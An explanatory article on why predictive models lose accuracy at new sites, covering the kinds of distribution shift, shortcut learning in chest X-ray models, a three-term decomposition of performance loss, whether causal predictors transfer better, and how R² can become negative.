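# Why predictive models degrade in new domains: domain shift, negative R² and the limits of cross-site validation

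## Domains, sites and the three kinds of shift

Domain shift is a difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data on which people later use it. It is a common reason why a model that scores well in one hospital, country or laboratory does badly in another. In *When Validation Fails*, Azam and Singh (2025) describe a typical case, a model that estimates blood pressure in intensive care from the rest of a patient's medical record. They fitted it to 7,167 stays in MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston hospital. On held-out patients from that database, its systolic predictions had a typical error of 14.8 mmHg. On 1,060 patients from eICU, a database that pools many other US hospitals, the error rose to 18.7 mmHg. Predicting the average pressure of those 1,060 patients every time would have been slightly more accurate. R², which is negative when a model predicts worse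 than such a constant, fell from 0.248 to −0.024.

A *domain* is a setting with its own joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which is how often each combination of measurements and outcomes occurs. A hospital, country, season or dataset can be a domain. A *site* is a domain that is a place or institution where somebody collected data. The *source* is the domain (or group of domains) that supplied the data for fitting the model, and the *target* is the domain where someone wants to use the model. Azam and Singh used MIMIC-III as the source and eICU as the target.

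### What an ordinary test score measures

A predictive model is a rule f that takes the inputs X of a case, such as age and heart rate, and returns a prediction f(X) of the outcome Y, such as blood pressure. A loss function puts a number on how bad each prediction is. For numerical outcomes the usual loss is the squared error, and its average over n cases is the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

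Errors of 10, 0 and −20 mmHg on three patients give a mean squared error of (100 + 0 + 400)/3 ≈ 167. The square root, about 12.9 mmHg, is in the same units as the outcome. It is larger than the average absolute error of 10 mmHg because squaring gives large errors more weight. The 14.8 and 18.7 mmHg above are also root mean squared errors.

Fitting a model means choosing f so that the loss is small on the training data. A flexible enough model can achieve this by memorising its training cases, so a small training loss doesn't show that it will predict new cases well. Analysts therefore hold out validation data, for choosing between versions of the model, and test data, which they ideally use only once, at the end. When cases are scarce, they often use k-fold cross-validation. They divide the data at random into k equal parts, or folds, fit the model on k − 1 of them, measure its error on the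 remaining one, and repeat until they have held out each fold once. With 1,000 cases and k = 10, each of the ten fits uses 900 cases, and every case gets one prediction from a model fitted without it.

These scores estimate the expected loss on new draws from the distribution P(X, Y) that produced the data. They do so under a condition that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) spells out: training and test cases are independent draws from one and the same distribution. Random splitting takes care of the "same distribution" part for the held-out cases, because chance alone decides which case lands in which fold. It does nothing for future cases. A target domain has some other distribution, Q(X, Y), and a score computed under P carries over to Q only as far as the two resemble each other. Pooling several hospitals before a random split doesn't solve this either. Patients from every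 hospital then sit in both the training folds and the test fold, so the score describes new patients at known hospitals. (Leaving out whole sites, one at a time, comes closer to the question of a new hospital.)

P and Q can differ greatly. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from students on a university campus. On any random split of this data, a classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by hormone levels, diet or anything else that varies with age. In a clinic, where the sick and the healthy are both older men, most of those differences would disappear.

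### Two ways to take a joint distribution apart

To describe how a target differs from a source, it helps to break the joint distribution into factors. Probability theory allows this in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the first product, P(X)P(Y|X), P(X) is how often each combination of inputs occurs, and P(Y|X) is the distribution of the outcome among cases with the same inputs. A predictive model has to get P(Y|X) right. In the second product, P(Y)P(X|Y), P(Y) is how common each outcome is, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs among cases with the same outcome. The two products are always equal, but a change between domains is often simple to describe with one and complicated with the other.

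*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X). *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of smoking and lung cancer. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, and how much. If we ignore passive smoking and other complications, it doesn't change the risk for a person who smokes as much as before, so P(Y|X) stays the same. Many authors include this second condition, that P(Y|X) is unchanged, in the definition of covariate shift. It is a strong assumption and should be stated in any argument that depends on it.

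*Conditional shift*, often called concept shift or concept drift, is a change in P(Y|X). *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, which are called "soda" in some regions and "pop" or "coke" in others. A model trained in one region to name drinks from photographs will misname them in a region where people use a different word, even though the drinks look the same.

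*Label shift*, also called prior probability shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. In flu season, more of the people in a doctor's waiting room have flu, but flu produces the same fever and cough as in summer.

Other papers use these terms in different senses. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions of covariate shift and found several under which P(Y|X) stays fixed and one under which it changes. In their own definitions, covariate shift applies only to problems where the inputs cause the outcome, and prior probability shift only to problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms. The direction of causation is a reasonable guide to which assumption to try first, but it can't show that the assumption holds at a particular site.

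### One change in the average, three explanations

Suppose a hospital sees 1,200 patients, half of them with a cough, and wants to predict who has a certain infection. The infection is present in 60% of patients with a cough and 20% of those without. A model fitted there predicts risks of 0.6 and 0.2 for the two groups, which match the actual rates. Three other hospitals also see 1,200 patients each, but each has 600 infected patients instead of 480. The numbers below are invented, and the outcome is 1 for an infected patient and 0 for anyone else.

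| Hospital | With a cough | Infected among them | Without a cough | Infected among them | All infected | Model's expected total | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 600 | 360 (60%) | 600 | 120 (20%) | 480 | 480 | 0.200 |
| Covariate shift, relation fixed | 900 | 540 (60%) | 300 | 60 (20%) | 600 | 600 | 0.220 |
| Label shift | 650 | 450 (69%) | 550 | 150 (27%) | 600 | 500 | 0.213 |
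| Conditional shift, inputs fixed | 600 | 420 (70%) | 600 | 180 (30%) | 600 | 480 | 0.220 |

The average outcome is 50% at each of the three new hospitals, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The model's error doesn't distinguish covariate shift from conditional shift either, because it is 0.220 under both. Under covariate shift, the model is still exactly right, and its error is higher only because more of the patients cough and their outcomes are harder to predict. No model using this one input could do better. Under conditional shift, the model is wrong for every patient, and predictions of 0.7 and 0.3 would reduce the error to 0.210.

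In the label-shift row, the same proportions of patients cough as at the source: three quarters of the infected (450 of 600, against 360 of 480) and one third of the uninfected. Label shift changes only P(Y) in the factorisation P(Y)P(X|Y), but here it has changed both factors of P(X)P(Y|X), and a patient with a cough now has a 69% chance of being infected.

Telling the three shifts apart requires enough target patients with both inputs and outcomes on record to compare infection rates within each group. Inputs alone are not enough. Suppose a hospital knows only that 650 of its 1,200 patients cough. If P(Y|X) is the same as at the source, it should expect 0.6 × 650 + 0.2 × 550 = 500 infections. If P(X|Y) is the same, the number of infections n must satisfy 0.75n + (1/3)(1,200 − n) = 650, which gives 600. Both answers fit everything the hospital has observed. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data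 to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that even with complete knowledge of the source distribution and of the target's inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target without some assumption that specifies P(Y|X) there.

Real shifts rarely fit a single row of that table. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a model whose AUC fell from 0.794 in internal testing to 0.717 on a large US health survey. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with diabetes above a randomly chosen person without it. Diabetes was less common in the survey (13.3% against 18.5%), which suggests label shift, but label shift alone would leave AUC unchanged because AUC doesn't depend on how many people have the disease. Something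 else must also have changed, and at least two other differences could explain the drop. The inputs had a different distribution, and the survey used self-reported diabetes where the original data had laboratory results.

In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote that shifts in both factors at once, which they considered impossible to solve, appear less often than the pure kinds. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, hold that joint shifts are "more common than not" in healthcare. Neither paper includes a count. The later view seems the safer default when testing a model at a new hospital, because patients, equipment and definitions of disease tend to differ together.

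Conditional shift can also occur without a change in the underlying biology. Suppose that at every hospital, 80% of unvaccinated and 40% of vaccinated patients with a cough have the infection. The infection rate among coughing patients is then 60% at a hospital where half of them are vaccinated and 70% where only a quarter are. If nobody records vaccination, P(Y|X) has shifted, and a model with cough as its only input cannot adjust. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) names such missing variables and hidden confounders as the reason conditional shift is prevalent in tabular data, such as hospital records and surveys. In image recognition, covariate shift is the more common problem, because people in different places mostly agree on what a picture shows.

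To find out which kind of shift they had, Azam and Singh refitted their blood-pressure model with extra weight on the MIMIC-III patients who most resembled those in eICU. This correction can work when only P(X) has changed. R² stayed negative, at −0.141, and they concluded that simple covariate shift could not explain the failure. The result is decent evidence but not proof, because weighting needs enough source patients who resemble the target's. They also capped the weights at 10 for stability, which limits how far the method can correct even a pure covariate shift.

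### Overfitting and failure to transfer

A model can also predict worse on new cases than on its training cases when there is no shift. *Overfitting* means the model has learned chance features of its training cases, so its error is higher on new cases from the same domain. *Failure to transfer* means the model does worse in another domain than on new cases from its own. Medical researchers check for overfitting with internal validation, which tests the model on held-out patients from the development population. They check for failure to transfer with what the review *From bedside to bench* calls external validation, which tests it on a different but related population.

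Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, measured both in the same data. They used 217 variables recorded at the start of five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients in all, to predict who would be in remission after four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of patients the model classified correctly among those who reached remission and the share among those who did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The model averaged 0.72 on the patients it was trained on, 0.60 in 10-fold cross-validation within each trial, and 0.54 on the other trials.

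Overfitting therefore accounts for 0.12 of the 0.22 by which the model seemed to beat guessing, and the move to another trial accounts for a further 0.06. This split is slightly uncertain because the team chose the model's settings from 400 combinations with the same cross-validation that produced the 0.60, which probably makes that figure slightly too high. The blood-pressure model's R² of 0.248 already excludes most of the loss from overfitting, because it came from patients held out of the fitting.

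More patients from the same trial, or a simpler model, would reduce overfitting, but neither would remove a difference between trials. Chekroud's team ran a leave-one-site-out test with trials in place of sites, fitting the model on four trials together and testing it on the fifth. The average was again 0.54. Among the reasons the team suggests, one applies well beyond psychiatry. A recruiting procedure or treatment protocol that is the same for everyone in a trial cannot be a predictor within that trial. However many patients the trial enrols, a model cannot learn from its data how outcomes would change under another protocol.

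A model that scores poorly at a new hospital may be failing on all patients there or only on those unlike the patients used to develop it. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) examined this with data from five hospitals that replace aortic valves through a catheter, grading each external patient by similarity to the development patients. Prediction error rose with dissimilarity at all five test hospitals, and more steeply at three of them. A model can therefore score poorly overall at a hospital with many dissimilar patients and still work for the rest.

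## What changes between sites and how to measure it

A model can lose accuracy at a new site because the patients differ from those used to develop it, as at the aortic-valve hospitals. It can also lose accuracy because nobody recorded a factor that drives the outcome, because the model relies on a shortcut that reveals the site, or because people measure the inputs or define the outcome differently. The right repair depends on the cause, so it helps to find the cause before changing the model.

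### A different mix of cases

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deliberately created this problem with US census data. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict whether a person has a job. Everyone in the training data was 25 or younger, as could happen if a survey team worked near a college campus. Most people of that age are still in school, which makes their employment easy to predict. The model's accuracy was 66% in the general population, about 17 percentage points lower than among people 25 or younger.

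A model fitted on people of all ages reached 73% in the general population, so the broader training data recovered only about 7 of the 17 lost points. Most of the other 10 were probably lost because older people's employment is harder for any model to predict from these inputs.

In a second version, Cai and colleagues kept all ages in the training data but over-represented young people. Accuracy in the general population was 69%. Refitting the model with more weight on the older people in the data raised accuracy to 80% without collecting new data. Reweighting could not have helped in the first version, because its training data included no older people.

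### Drivers that nobody recorded

Cai and colleagues also trained an employment model on data from West Virginia and tested it on data from Maryland, after deleting education level from both. Accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to have more education, and education affects employment, so deleting it created a conditional shift, like the unrecorded vaccinations in the infection example.

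When the team put education back and refitted the model on West Virginia alone, it reached 70% in Maryland. Adding a variable can therefore be easier than collecting enough labelled data from the target to train a new model. However, the team knew which variable was missing, which most analysts don't.

Sometimes the missing variable isn't available at all. In *FLUXtrapolation*, Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied models that estimate how much carbon dioxide and water vapour an ecosystem exchanges with the air. Researchers measure these flows, or fluxes, with instruments on towers and use the models to predict them where there are no towers. The models can therefore only use inputs that exist everywhere, such as weather and satellite images. Soil and the plants growing beneath the trees also affect the fluxes, but global data on them are partial or absent.

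### Shortcuts that identify the site

A shortcut is a pattern in the inputs that predicts the outcome only because of how someone assembled the data. The best-known example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital, and from both together. They then tested the networks on new patients from the same places and on X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network. The AUCs were:

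| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The 0.931 is far higher than anything else in the table, including the same network's scores at NIH and at Mount Sinai separately. It is so high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have an AUC of 0.857 on the whole dataset. With ties counted as half, this AUC is the average of two shares: the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai (14,515 of 15,868, or 91.5%) and the share of pneumonia-free X-rays that come from NIH (110,767 of 138,648, or 79.9%). Zech and colleagues measured an AUC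 of 0.861 for this rule on the test patients.

A network can follow this rule because it can tell the hospitals apart. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

To test whether prevalence was responsible, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. In one set, both hospitals had a rate of 5%, while in others, one hospital had 9% and the other 1%. The unequal sets gave higher AUCs on new patients from the same two hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana. This experiment is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the original three datasets also differed in age, illness and how people had labelled the images.

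The network scored as well in Indiana as it did within either of the hospitals it was trained on: 0.815, compared with 0.733 within NIH and 0.805 within Mount Sinai. (Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.) The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore doesn't show that the network got worse at reading X-rays in Indiana. The 0.931 was higher because it included easy comparisons between X-rays from a hospital with many cases and X-rays from one with few, which the Indiana data lacked.

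Comparing networks on the same patients, down a column of the table, reveals real failures of transfer. At Mount Sinai, the NIH network scored 0.695 and the local one 0.802. The loss was much smaller at NIH, where the Mount Sinai network scored 0.717 and the local one 0.750.

Shortcuts are still a problem in newer work. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026) examines photoacoustic imaging, which sends light into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. Differences between two devices created a shortcut, so a network could use the device's "fingerprint" in place of signs of disease. A single device can also create a shortcut, because its sensor wears out and its software changes. If a team scans all its patients first and the healthy volunteers months later, this drift separates the two groups. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists further cases from medical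 imaging, including one in which the scanner's identity predicted hip-fracture labels perfectly.

Researchers can look for shortcuts by trying to predict the outcome from information that should be irrelevant. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* (2025) did this with the brand, software version, location and cart number of the machines that recorded the heart traces. If such details predict heart attacks, a shortcut exists, whether or not the model uses it. Researchers can also cover parts of an image and measure how the AUC changes. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), this gave strong evidence that networks relied on irrelevant parts of chest X-rays. The AUC gave no sign of a shortcut in glaucoma detection from photographs of the eye. However, a negative result from this test is less informative than a positive one, because a network may still depend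 on the wrong feature within the right region.

### Changed measurements and outcome definitions

The label "pneumonia" meant slightly different things in Zech and colleagues' three datasets because each was labelled by a different method. In Indiana, people assigned the labels after reading the radiologists' reports. NIH used software with hand-coded language rules. For Mount Sinai, the team trained a language-processing model on 405 reports they had labelled by hand. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates may come from these methods rather than from the patients.

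A stricter definition of the disease can also lower a model's score. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* (2023) compared four networks that sort children's chest X-rays into normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. The best scored an average F1 of 0.84 on a public dataset from Guangzhou. F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive calls that are right. The team ran the same experiments on images from a hospital in Hainan, where the diagnosis also drew on tests for the pathogen. Average F1 was up to 0.19 lower there, and F1 for viral pneumonia was up to 0.32 lower.

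Such a drop may be a failure of transfer, or an X-ray may contain too little information to predict the result of a pathogen test. In the second case, a network trained in Hainan would also score lower there. Distinguishing the two explanations requires comparing an imported model with a local one on the same labels.

Inputs also change between sites. Fries and colleagues mention that flux towers differ in their instruments and in how each site's team processes the data. If a sensor always reads too high by the same amount, it adds a constant error, called an offset error, to a linear model's predictions. A new site may also not record some variable, so the analyst has to guess its values before the model can run.

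Pretraining on large amounts of other data doesn't remove these problems. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested TabPFN v2, a transformer (the type of neural network used in language models) pretrained on synthetic tables. It takes the labelled and unlabelled rows of a new table together and predicts the missing labels without further fitting. It has beaten older methods on many ordinary benchmarks, but Cheng and colleagues found that its performance dropped substantially under conditional shift and that it was especially sensitive to missing columns. They recommend it for small datasets with balanced classes under covariate shift, and tree-based models for general use under changing conditions.

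This may be because TabPFN v2 infers the relation between inputs and outcome from the labelled rows it receives. If all of these rows come from the source, nothing in them indicates that the relation is different in the target.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy into three terms

When a model has lost accuracy at a new site and outcomes are known for some cases there, the method of Cai and colleagues can estimate how much of the loss comes from a shift in which inputs occur and how much from a shift in how the outcome depends on them. Averaging over all cases combines the two shifts, so the method compares the source and target sites on the same mix of inputs.

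Let p(x) and q(x) be how often inputs x occur in the source and in the target. The common mix, or shared distribution S, is proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is large where x is common in both domains and close to zero where x is rare in either. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on source cases with inputs x, and R_Q(x) its average loss on target cases with those inputs. The total change in loss is then a sum of three terms, where E_P, E_S and E_Q are averages over the source, shared and target mix:

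E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The equation always balances, because the two middle quantities, E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q], each appear once with a plus and once with a minus.

Nobody has a sample from S, but one can imitate it by weighting the cases at hand. The weights come from a classifier that tells source from target inputs:

1. Measure the model's loss on labelled target cases and on source cases held out of the fitting. Using the training cases would add overfitting to the apparent effect of the shift.
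2. Pool the inputs of both domains, without the outcomes, and train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a case with inputs x came from the target.
3. If the pool holds equally many cases from each domain, weight each source case by π(x) and each target case by 1 − π(x). If a share α of the pool comes from the target, divide both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)).
4. Compute the weighted average loss in each domain. These two averages estimate E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q].
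5. Subtract neighbouring averages to get the three terms, and repeat the whole procedure on resampled data to see how uncertain they are.

The weights work because π(x) equals q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) when the pool has equal numbers of source and target cases. Multiplying the source frequency p(x) by π(x) therefore gives the same shared distribution as multiplying the target frequency q(x) by 1 − π(x).

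In a hypothetical example, 75% of patients at the source hospital are under 65, compared with 25% at the target hospital. If both hospitals contribute the same number of patients to a pool, a patient under 65 has a 0.25 probability of coming from the target, and an older patient has a 0.75 probability. Weighting each source patient by this probability gives 0.75 × 0.25 for the younger group and 0.25 × 0.75 for the older group. These products are equal, so each group makes up half of the shared mix.

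| Mix of patients | Loss measured at | Error rate under 65 | Error rate 65 and over | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (75% / 25%) | Source | 10% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Shared (50% / 50%) | Source | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Shared (50% / 50%) | Target | 14% | 30% | 22% |
| Target (25% / 75%) | Target | 14% | 30% | 26% |

The error rate rises by 13.5 points, from 12.5% to 26%. This rise is the sum of three terms: 15 − 12.5 = 2.5, 22 − 15 = 7 and 26 − 22 = 4. The 7-point term, about half of the total, comes from the model doing worse on patients of the same age group.

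For the employment model without education, Cai and colleagues estimated 0.78, 6.29 and 1.35 percentage points. (They add up to 8.4, which matches the fall from 70% to 61% apart from rounding.)

The first term, 0.78 points, is the part of the loss from inputs that occur in both states but are harder to predict than West Virginia's usual mix. It would be large if Maryland had more people from groups that the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, in which case reweighting the West Virginia data to resemble Maryland and refitting the model might help. Here the term is not much larger than its standard error of 0.66.

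The middle term, 6.29 points with a standard error of 0.97, is the loss from conditional shift and the only one of the three terms that is clearly different from zero. Reweighting West Virginia's data cannot correct this loss. Correcting it requires either labelled data from Maryland or a variable that explains the difference, which in this case was education.

The last term, 1.35 points with a standard error of 0.68, reflects people who are common in Maryland and rare in West Virginia. A large value would be a reason to survey these people, because models often predict poorly for groups with little training data.

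For the model trained only on people up to 25, the terms were 0.23, −0.01 and 17.21 points. The large last term clearly favours collecting data on older people. When the young were merely over-represented, the terms were 2.03, 0.27 and 5.15. Because the first term was larger than before, Cai and colleagues thought reweighting might be enough, and it did work. But the last term was still more than twice as large as the first, so someone going by size alone would have chosen to collect new data. Cai and colleagues call the division between the two covariate terms, the first and last, somewhat arbitrary. It is safer to add them together and check directly whether the source has enough cases of the kind that the target needs.

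The same method can explain why a repair fails. Cai and colleagues applied it to models trained on satellite images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. They compared an ordinary network with a domain-adversarial one, which is trained to produce internal features that look alike in source and target. They used the internal features in place of the inputs x.

| Network | First covariate term | Conditional term | Second covariate term |
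|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

Making two domains look the same is not useful if the features no longer relate to the outcome in the same way in both. Adversarial training shrank both covariate terms, as intended, but the relation between the features and the land use in the picture became less stable, and the network was no more accurate on the later images.

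### Where inputs do not overlap

The conditional term covers only inputs that occur in both domains. If the source has nobody over 25, R_P(x) does not exist for a 50-year-old, so all of the loss on the target's 50-year-olds goes into the last term. In the census experiment this attribution was correct, because the team had changed only the age mix. If employment patterns among older people had also differed, the method would have assigned that loss to covariate shift too. A conditional term near zero therefore means only that the relation looks stable where the domains overlap.

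With images, there can be no overlap at all. A classifier that identifies the hospital correctly for 99.95% of X-rays gives values of π(x) close to 0 or 1 for almost every image. Nearly every case then gets a weight near zero, and the result depends on a few unusual images. One solution is to use a summary of the inputs, such as age and sex or a network's internal features, as Cai and colleagues did with the satellite images. The terms then refer to that summary, and any difference it leaves out becomes part of the conditional term.

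A classifier that can separate two hospitals does not prove that the differences between them harm the model. It may rely on a billing code that has no effect on the model's predictions. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and offers a finer breakdown, which estimates how much each variable contributes to the change in loss. Suppose a model for hospital readmission does worse on patients with heart failure because some diagnosis codes have different frequencies among them. Retraining may help if these patients really have other illnesses, but if their doctors record the same illnesses differently, it may be better to change the recording practice. The decomposition can identify the codes, but someone still has to find out which explanation is true.

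Averages can also hide a large loss in a small group. If accuracy falls by 20 points for a tenth of patients and stays the same for everyone else, the overall fall is only 2 points. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) therefore test whether any subgroup above a chosen size has lost more than a chosen amount. They test separately for covariate and conditional shift. This yes-or-no test needs less data than estimating the size of every effect.

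Their analysis starts from a two-term split, which first changes the patient mix fully to the target's and then changes the relation. In the invented hospital example, applying the source's error rates to the target's patients gives 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 20 = 17.5%. Covariate shift then accounts for 5 points and conditional shift for 8.5, compared with 6.5 and 7 in the three-term split. Both splits are valid, but they measure the change in the relation on different groups of patients, so a stated share of the loss is meaningless without the patient mix used to compute it.

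Cai and colleagues' method also requires a loss that is an average over individual cases, such as squared error or the share of wrong predictions. It therefore doesn't apply directly to F1 or to AUC, which compares pairs of cases.

### Which kind of shift is more common

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest evidence for tabular data. The 2025 version of its benchmark, WhyShift, covers eight datasets and 172 source-target pairs. The researchers tested 45 methods in 90,000 configurations. Conditional shift was the most common kind, although most machine-learning research on shifts focuses on changes in the inputs. Methods designed to be robust to shift did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of basic model and its settings mattered more than the details of the robust method.

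This is good evidence against assuming a fixed relation in tabular data. It is weaker evidence about how often conditional shift occurs in general, because that depends on which variables a dataset contains. For example, the difference between West Virginia and Maryland is mostly a conditional shift if the dataset omits education. Adding education turns part of the same difference into a covariate shift, because education is then a known input and Maryland has more people with high levels of it.

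Fries and colleagues measured both kinds of shift in ecological data, using hourly records from 207 tower sites between 2015 and 2022. In the temporal test, models trained on data from 2015–2018 predicted 2019–2022 at the same sites. In the spatial test, they predicted 40 randomly chosen new sites. In the temperature test, the new sites were the 40 warmest, so the models had to extrapolate to a hotter climate.

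To measure covariate shift, the team trained a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and recorded its balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 when the two look the same. Accuracy was lowest in the temporal test, higher in the spatial test and highest in the temperature test. To measure conditional shift, they weighted the test cases to match the training inputs, left out cases without a counterpart in the other group, and calculated how much the model's root mean squared error increased compared with held-out training data. The table gives this increase for three fluxes. The figures in brackets come from weighting both groups to their shared distribution instead.

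| Flux | Temporal | Spatial | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evapotranspiration (water lost to the air) | 14.1% (13.5%) | 7.5% (5.8%) | 21.1% (17.3%) |
| Gross primary productivity (carbon taken up by plants) | 13.5% (12.0%) | 16.6% (11.2%) | 2.4% (8.0%) |
| Net ecosystem exchange (overall carbon balance) | 9.1% (7.7%) | 9.2% (4.7%) | 3.2% (7.0%) |

Conditional shift doesn't rank the tests in the same order as covariate shift for any of the three fluxes. For evapotranspiration it was smallest at random new sites, and for the two carbon fluxes it was smallest in the temperature test under the first weighting. The temporal test is perhaps the most surprising, because its inputs had changed least, yet the error rose by 9% to 14% at sites the models were trained on. A model's error can therefore rise even when a classifier can barely separate old data from new.

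The size of some effects depends on the weighting. For gross primary productivity in the temperature test, the increase is 2.4% on the training mix and 8.0% on the shared one. The published uncertainties, at most about one percentage point, come from repeating the random data splits. They don't include the effect of choosing a different set of 40 test sites, which could be larger.

Fries and colleagues expected missing drivers to matter most for net ecosystem exchange, but the percentage increases in its prediction error from training to test sites are mostly smaller than those for evapotranspiration. This is possibly because the missing drivers vary as much among the training sites as between training and test sites. Predictions would then be poor everywhere, and the error would increase little from training to test in percentage terms.

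### Whether causal predictors transfer better

Because relations between inputs and outcomes change so often, it seems sensible to keep only the inputs that cause the outcome. The argument is that high blood pressure may be associated with diabetes for different reasons in different populations, but a cause should have the same effect everywhere. A theorem supports this idea under two assumptions. The data must include all direct causes of the outcome, and the target must differ from the source only through changes to the inputs, however large, while the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same. A model built on the direct causes then has the smallest possible worst-case error.

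In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used published research to sort the inputs for each task. "Causal" inputs almost certainly affect the outcome, and the outcome has no plausible effect on them. "Arguably causal" inputs include the causal ones and others that may affect the outcome. In the diabetes task, 4 of the 25 inputs were causal, including education and former smoking. Another 13 were only arguably causal, such as obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. Six, including high blood pressure, were "anti-causal", meaning that diabetes affects them.

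They trained a range of models on each set of inputs and tested them in the original domains and in a new one. In all 16 tasks, the models with every input had the best accuracy in both, within statistical error. The arguably causal set came second and the causal set last. In 7 tasks, the models with every input also had a significantly smaller drop in accuracy in the new domain. The causal inputs gave a smaller drop, which could make a less accurate model attractive, only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

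This result was likely in part because the causal sets were small. They had only 5 of 7,491 inputs in each of the two intensive-care tasks, and in 7 tasks the models trained on them did little more than predict the majority outcome. But Nastl and Hardt's other evidence does not depend on such small sets. In all five tasks with anti-causal inputs, adding them to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. Algorithms designed to find stable causal relations did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal inputs. Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of inputs for each task, and almost none beat the full set. The exceptions all came from predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, and they all left out the skill that the question tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

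These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees good performance in the worst case. The 16 new domains may be far from the worst. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal inputs gave better predictions only when the shift was strong. The theorem also assumes that the data include every direct cause, which is unlikely for a survey or a hospital database. If a cause is missing, an anti-causal input can partly replace it. High blood pressure, for example, contains information about a person's diabetes that education and smoking history do not. Nastl and Hardt also cite research suggesting that causal methods help in two other hospital tasks, one of them predicting deaths after a change of clinical information system.

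For ordinary tabular data, then, discarding inputs because they are not causes is more likely to reduce accuracy at a new site than to protect it. High blood pressure does not cause diabetes, but the two are linked through the body, and that link exists at other hospitals too. The hospital marks in Zech and colleagues' X-rays do not cause pneumonia either, but they were linked to it only because someone had pooled two hospitals with very different rates of the disease. Before dropping an input, it is more useful to check whether its relation to the outcome holds across sites than to ask whether it is a cause.

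## How R² is computed and why it can be negative

Whatever has changed between two sites, people usually report the resulting loss of accuracy as a single score. For numerical outcomes such as blood pressure or crop yield, this score is often R². It compares the model's squared error with the squared error of predicting one constant, c, for every case:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / Σ(yᵢ − c)²

R² compares a model's errors with those of a constant prediction, usually the average outcome in the test data. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that is as accurate as the constant scores 0. A less accurate model scores below 0, with no lower limit, because its errors can be arbitrarily large.

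Suppose three patients stay in hospital for 10, 12 and 14 days, and a model predicts 13, 14 and 15. Its squared errors add up to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. Predicting the average of 12 days for everyone gives a total of 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. R² is therefore 1 − 14/8 = −0.75, although the model ranked the patients correctly by length of stay.

R² can be negative despite its name, which comes from ordinary regression, where R² on the training data equals the square of r, the correlation between predictions and outcomes. On other data, R² and r² can differ widely. In *Beware of R2*, Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler (2015) mention a review that covered eight definitions of R². They recommend the definition above because it works for any method of prediction.

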